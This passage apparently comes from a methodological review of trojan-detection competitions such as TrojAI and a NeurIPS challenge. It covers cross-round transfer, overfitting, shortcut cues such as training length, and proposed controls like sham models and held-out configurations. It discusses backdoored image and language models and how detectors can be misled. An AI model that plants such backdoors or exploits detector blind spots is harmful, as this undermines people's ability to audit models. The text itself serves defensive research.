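| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 2 | good | weak | weak |
| ARM-UCSD | Round 3 | poor | good | poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 3 | weak | good | weak |
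| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 3 | good | good | poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 4 | poor | poor | good |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 4 | good | fair | good |

*For Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, the good and fair results on earlier rounds come from only some of its submissions.*

Most detectors did well only on their own round. The exception was Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, whose later submissions also worked on earlier rounds. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the program.

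However, the detectors in the table transferred successfully only to earlier rounds. When the team built its Round 4 detectors, it already had labeled models from Rounds 2 and 3 and could have trained or tuned on them. Reese and colleagues had expected detectors to become more general as the teams saw more kinds of models. No detector did well on a round later than the one it was built for, which is the harder test because the later models didn't exist when the team wrote the detector.

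Cross-entropy may also make transfer look worse than it was, because a detector with poorly calibrated probabilities can still rank the models of a new round fairly well. The color scale stops at 0.69, the score for always predicting 0.5, so a detector that is guessing looks the same on the charts as one that is confidently wrong. The AUC for each combination would have been more informative.

### Overfitting in Round 4

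In the second study, the test team ran the Round 4 submissions on the training, test and holdout models to see whether teams had overfitted their detectors to the training or test models.

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers clearly overfitted to the training models early on. After a poor first attempt, its next three submissions did very well on the training models and badly on the test and holdout models. The following submission did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it passed the round. Its last three submissions were much worse, possibly because the team was trying new techniques after passing.

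TrinitySRITrojAI's first submission was hardly better than guessing. Later submissions improved gradually on the test and holdout models, and the last one improved on them again but did worse on the training models. A related team, TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU, made many submissions but never came close to passing.

None of these teams did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, which is good evidence that repeated submissions didn't inflate the Round 4 scores by letting teams fit their detectors to the test models. The comparison can't show whether the detectors relied on shortcut cues, because those would be present in all three sets.

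### Why failure on another round is ambiguous

A detector that had learned a cue specific to one round would fail on the others, but so would one that detected a kind of trojan the other rounds didn't contain.

The change from Round 2 to Round 3 was the smallest. According to *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020), the organizers kept the design and added adversarial training, with settings that varied from model to model. They had moved on from Round 2 partly because of "concerns over false positives" in its data. Adversarial training changes a network's weights and its response to small patches, so it could have made even a detector that was finding real trojans perform worse.

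Round 4 changed the trojans themselves. TrojAI (2020) told entrants in *Round4 Is Now Live* that the triggers would be subtler, that one model could contain several, and that a trigger could work only under certain conditions. A detector that looks for a patch that works anywhere on a sign would miss a trojan that responds only to a patch in the lower left corner. A detector that had learned that trojaned models train for longer would also fail if the organizers had evened out the training lengths. The table would list both detectors as "good" on their own round and "poor" on Round 4.

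Including Round 1 would have complicated the study further, because Round 1 had three architectures and Round 2 had more than 20. A detector trained on Round 1 could have failed on Round 2 simply because its training data lacked most of the architectures.

Success on another round is also ambiguous, because the same organizers made all three rounds. If their trojaned models always trained for longer, a detector that estimates training length would transfer between rounds. Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors can overfit to "specific round characteristics", which could mean either shortcut cues or the kinds of trigger used in a round. Telling these apart requires controlled experiments that change only one factor at a time.

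### A classifier given only the training settings

The cheapest control needs no new models. It tests whether the recorded training settings predict which models are trojaned.

NIST published the necessary files for Round 2. A table lists the properties of every model, and each model's folder contains its configuration and its results after each epoch. An analyst would first delete everything that exists only for trojaned models, such as the trigger's color and size, because even a blank entry in one of these columns would show that a model is clean. The analyst would then train a standard classifier, such as a random forest, on the remaining settings and test it on models it had not seen.

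Testing on unseen models matters because NIST did not control every setting in Round 2. It lists architecture, for example, as recorded but not controlled. With about 50 training models per architecture, some architectures will by chance have noticeably more trojaned models than others. A classifier can learn these chance differences, but only systematic differences will recur in new models.

An AUC clearly above 0.5 would show that the population contains a configuration cue or a selection cue. If the analyst used all 1,392 Round 2 models and repeatedly held some out, the AUC of a useless classifier would vary by only about 0.015, so the test could detect even a small cue. The test would be worth running twice, once with settings alone and once with results such as final accuracy added, because two groups with the same settings can still differ in accuracy.

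None of the studies discussed here reports running this control on a trojan detection competition. A positive result would show that a detector's score could have come partly from something other than trojans. It would not prove that any particular detector used the cue, because detectors are given weights, not settings.

### A precedent from membership inference

A control of this kind undermined a set of published scores for membership-inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. To test such an attack on a language model, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). They often collect the non-members afterward, because the model's developers didn't set any aside.

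*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested whether texts in a model's training data ("members") can be told apart from other texts without using the model. Its "blind" classifiers used only the texts. One searched for dates. Another used word counts from 80 percent of the texts to learn which words go with members, and was tested on the other 20 percent. A third looked for rare words and phrases that appear almost only in members.

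In the WikiMIA dataset, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 onward. The researchers measured what percentage of members each method could identify while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the non-members. The best published attack, which used the language model, identified 43.2 percent of the members. A rule that predicted "member" whenever a text mentioned no date from 2023 or later identified 52.3 percent, and the word-counting classifier identified 94.7 percent.

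Blind classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined, though sometimes only narrowly. The attacks' scores on these datasets are therefore not evidence that they can detect membership, although this result doesn't prove that they were recognizing dates or vocabulary.

Matching the groups on the most obvious difference did not always help. One dataset of old books matched members and non-members by year of publication. But Project Gutenberg, the online library that supplied the books, had at some point changed the format of the text it adds at the front of each book. For example, a link changed from ".htm" to ".html". A blind classifier could exploit small differences like this one.

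Das and colleagues recommend comparing every attack with strong blind baselines, or using models whose members and non-members came from a random split. A trojan competition could do the equivalent by first choosing every model's settings and random seed, then randomly choosing which models get a trojan. The organizers would still have to make sure that their release filter didn't undo the balance.

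The comparison with trojan detection is inexact because a membership attack can read a date directly from the text, while a trojan detector has to infer the training settings from the weights and may do so badly. But the weights also contain information that the settings don't. A settings-only classifier can therefore overstate or understate how much a detector could gain from shortcuts.

### Interpreting an AUC of 0.95 beside a baseline of 0.76

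Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.95 on some round and a settings-only classifier has 0.76, as in the earlier example where trojaned models trained for 25 epochs on average and clean ones for 20. The 0.76 is what a program could score by using the settings, but this detector may not use them at all, so the difference of 0.19 does not show how much of its score comes from trojans.

Even if the detector does use them, AUCs don't add up in this way. Suppose it combines the epoch count with an independent sign of the trojan, and both are normally distributed with equal spread in the two groups. The AUC is then Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the gap between the group averages in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to *d* = 1 and an AUC of 0.95 to *d* = 2.33. When a detector combines two independent pieces of evidence in the best possible way, the squares of their gaps add:

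2.33² = 1² + *d*²

This gives *d* ≈ 2.10 for the trojan signal, which would have an AUC of 0.93 on its own. Without the epoch cue, the detector's AUC would fall by only 0.02. Subtracting the baseline would have given the trojan signal an AUC of just 0.69, or 0.19 above chance.

The opposite error is also possible if the settings-only classifier missed a cue, such as a combination of optimizer and learning rate that occurs mostly in trojaned models. A detector could then get its entire score by recognizing that combination from the weights.

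A better approach is to compare only models with identical settings. The analyst pairs each trojaned model with the clean models that share its settings and counts how often the detector ranks the trojaned model higher. A settings-only classifier scores exactly 0.5 on these pairs because it can't tell the two models apart. The table shows how three detectors, each with an overall AUC of 0.95, would score on this test.

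| What the detector uses | Overall AUC | AUC among models with identical settings |
|---|---|---|
| Only signs of the trojan | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Signs of the trojan and the epoch count | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Only a combination of settings | 0.95 | 0.50 |

If a dozen settings vary freely, hardly any two models will agree on all of them, so it is difficult to find enough matches. The analyst could instead pair models to which the settings-only classifier assigns similar probabilities of being trojaned. Medical researchers use this method, called propensity-score matching, to compare patients who did and did not receive a treatment. The matching is only as good as the classifier, so it would not expose the third detector if the classifier had missed the combination.

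Organizers can avoid the problem by training the models in matched pairs, as Kalogeropoulos and colleagues did with their twins. But identical settings don't remove differences that the poisoned data cause, such as a surplus of one label.

### Copies with poisoned data but no working trojan

To remove those differences as well, the organizers would have to pair each trojaned model with a sham copy that goes through the same procedure but ends up without a trojan.

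For the traffic-sign classifier, suppose the attacker takes 1,000 pictures of stop signs, adds a yellow square to each and relabels them "speed limit". The copy would start from the same random seed and use the same settings, but its training data would have 1,000 additional pictures of real speed limit signs in place of those stop signs. It would also have 1,000 yellow squares spread over signs of every class, all with their correct labels. Both training sets would then contain the same number of yellow squares and the same number of each label, but only the first network would learn that a yellow square means "speed limit". The images can't match perfectly, because the copy's training set has fewer stop signs.

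The next table gives the AUC of two imaginary detectors when they compare trojaned models, sham copies and ordinary clean models.

| Comparison | Detector that finds trojans | Detector that finds the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned and clean | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trojaned and sham | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Sham and clean | 0.50 | 0.95 |

A competition normally publishes only the first row. A score near 0.5 in the second row, like that of the detector on the right, would show that the detector relies on a shortcut. Real detectors would probably fall in between.

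Nobody seems to have run this control deliberately, and the mislabeled models that NIST lists for the first TrojAI round are too few to substitute for it. Reese and colleagues estimate 5 to 10 hours per model, so training a hundred image models would take 500 to 1,000 hours on one A100 processor, a small addition to a round with over a thousand models.

Reese and colleagues describe the closest available evidence, a study of weak trojans. Researchers reran TrojAI detectors on models that NIST had trained for two language rounds but left out because their trojans didn't work well enough.

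In the question-answering round of August 2023, a trojaned model needed an F1 score above 0.75 for giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present to be released. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, although they answered ordinary questions about as well as the released ones. The researchers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the rejected models and the original clean models, and the median AUC fell by less than 0.05.

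They took this as a sign that the detectors had not overfitted to strong trojans. That is a reasonable reading, but the same result would also be expected if the detectors were responding to the poisoning procedure, which the rejected models had also gone through. Because a trojan that works some of the time is still a trojan, only tests on models in which it had failed completely could show which explanation is right.

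In the language-model round of April 2024, every trigger in a released model had to work more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers found 12 models that performed well on ordinary tasks but whose triggers all fell short of this threshold. Four teams' detectors had achieved a perfect AUC on the original test set, but their results on these weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

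We would expect a large drop from a detector that depends on a working trojan. However, NIST had trained the models for this round for 1 to 16 epochs. If the weak trojans came mostly from the shorter runs, a detector that relied on signs of long training would also have done worse. The original test set had only 12 models, so some of the perfect scores may have been partly luck.

### Clean models with the same fine-tuning

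When organizers insert trojans by fine-tuning, they can make a simpler kind of sham model by fine-tuning clean models on harmless data with the same settings and loss functions.

If a detector gives high scores to clean models that had extra training and low scores to clean models that did not, it has learned to recognize fine-tuning. This control matters most for the NeurIPS 2022 results, but no one has published it.

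NIST (in its April 2024 round) and Lelle fine-tuned their clean models as well as their trojaned ones, which partly controls for the effects of fine-tuning. Edraki and colleagues instead trained every model in their collection from scratch, which they considered necessary to prevent dataset bias. This removes any trace of a shared parent model, but the clean and trojaned groups could still differ in how long they trained.

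### Held-out configurations and a second insertion method

The controls so far change the models that a detector has to classify, but organizers can also limit the models it learns from. To hold out a configuration, such as a certain learning rate and optimizer, they remove every clean and trojaned model with that configuration from the training set and test the detector only on those models. They repeat this for each configuration and compare the average AUC with the AUC from an ordinary random split.

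A large drop suggests the detector had memorized which configurations tend to be trojaned. An AUC well below 0.5 would be stronger evidence, because it would mean the detector had learned a rule that is backward for the new models. But a drop could also mean that trojans leave different marks under different settings. The control can't detect a cue that is present in every configuration. If all the trojaned models trained for longer than their clean counterparts, holding out one learning rate would not reveal this cue.

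Edraki and colleagues report that their detector worked well on different architectures and on triggers it had not seen. Their method needs labeled models only to set a threshold, so it had little opportunity to memorize configurations. They say that detectors trained on many labeled models generalize poorly to models from other sources. Huster and colleagues held out one of two triggers in their clothing-image experiment, but no training settings.

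The last control is to insert the same trojans in a different way, for example by editing weights directly instead of poisoning data. The organizers keep the triggers, target classes and clean models the same, check that both kinds of trojan work equally well, and run the detector without retraining it. If it separates trojaned models from clean ones almost perfectly for the first method but no better than chance for the second, it has learned a trace left by the first method. If it does equally well on both, it has learned something that at least two methods have in common.

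The clean models should stay the same, or at least come from the same source as the new trojaned ones. If one team made the clean models and another made the trojaned ones, a detector could score well by recognizing which team made each model.

The final round of the NeurIPS challenge came closest to this control, but both of its insertion methods may have involved further training of clean networks. A stricter version would use two methods with as little in common as possible and add clean networks given the same further training.
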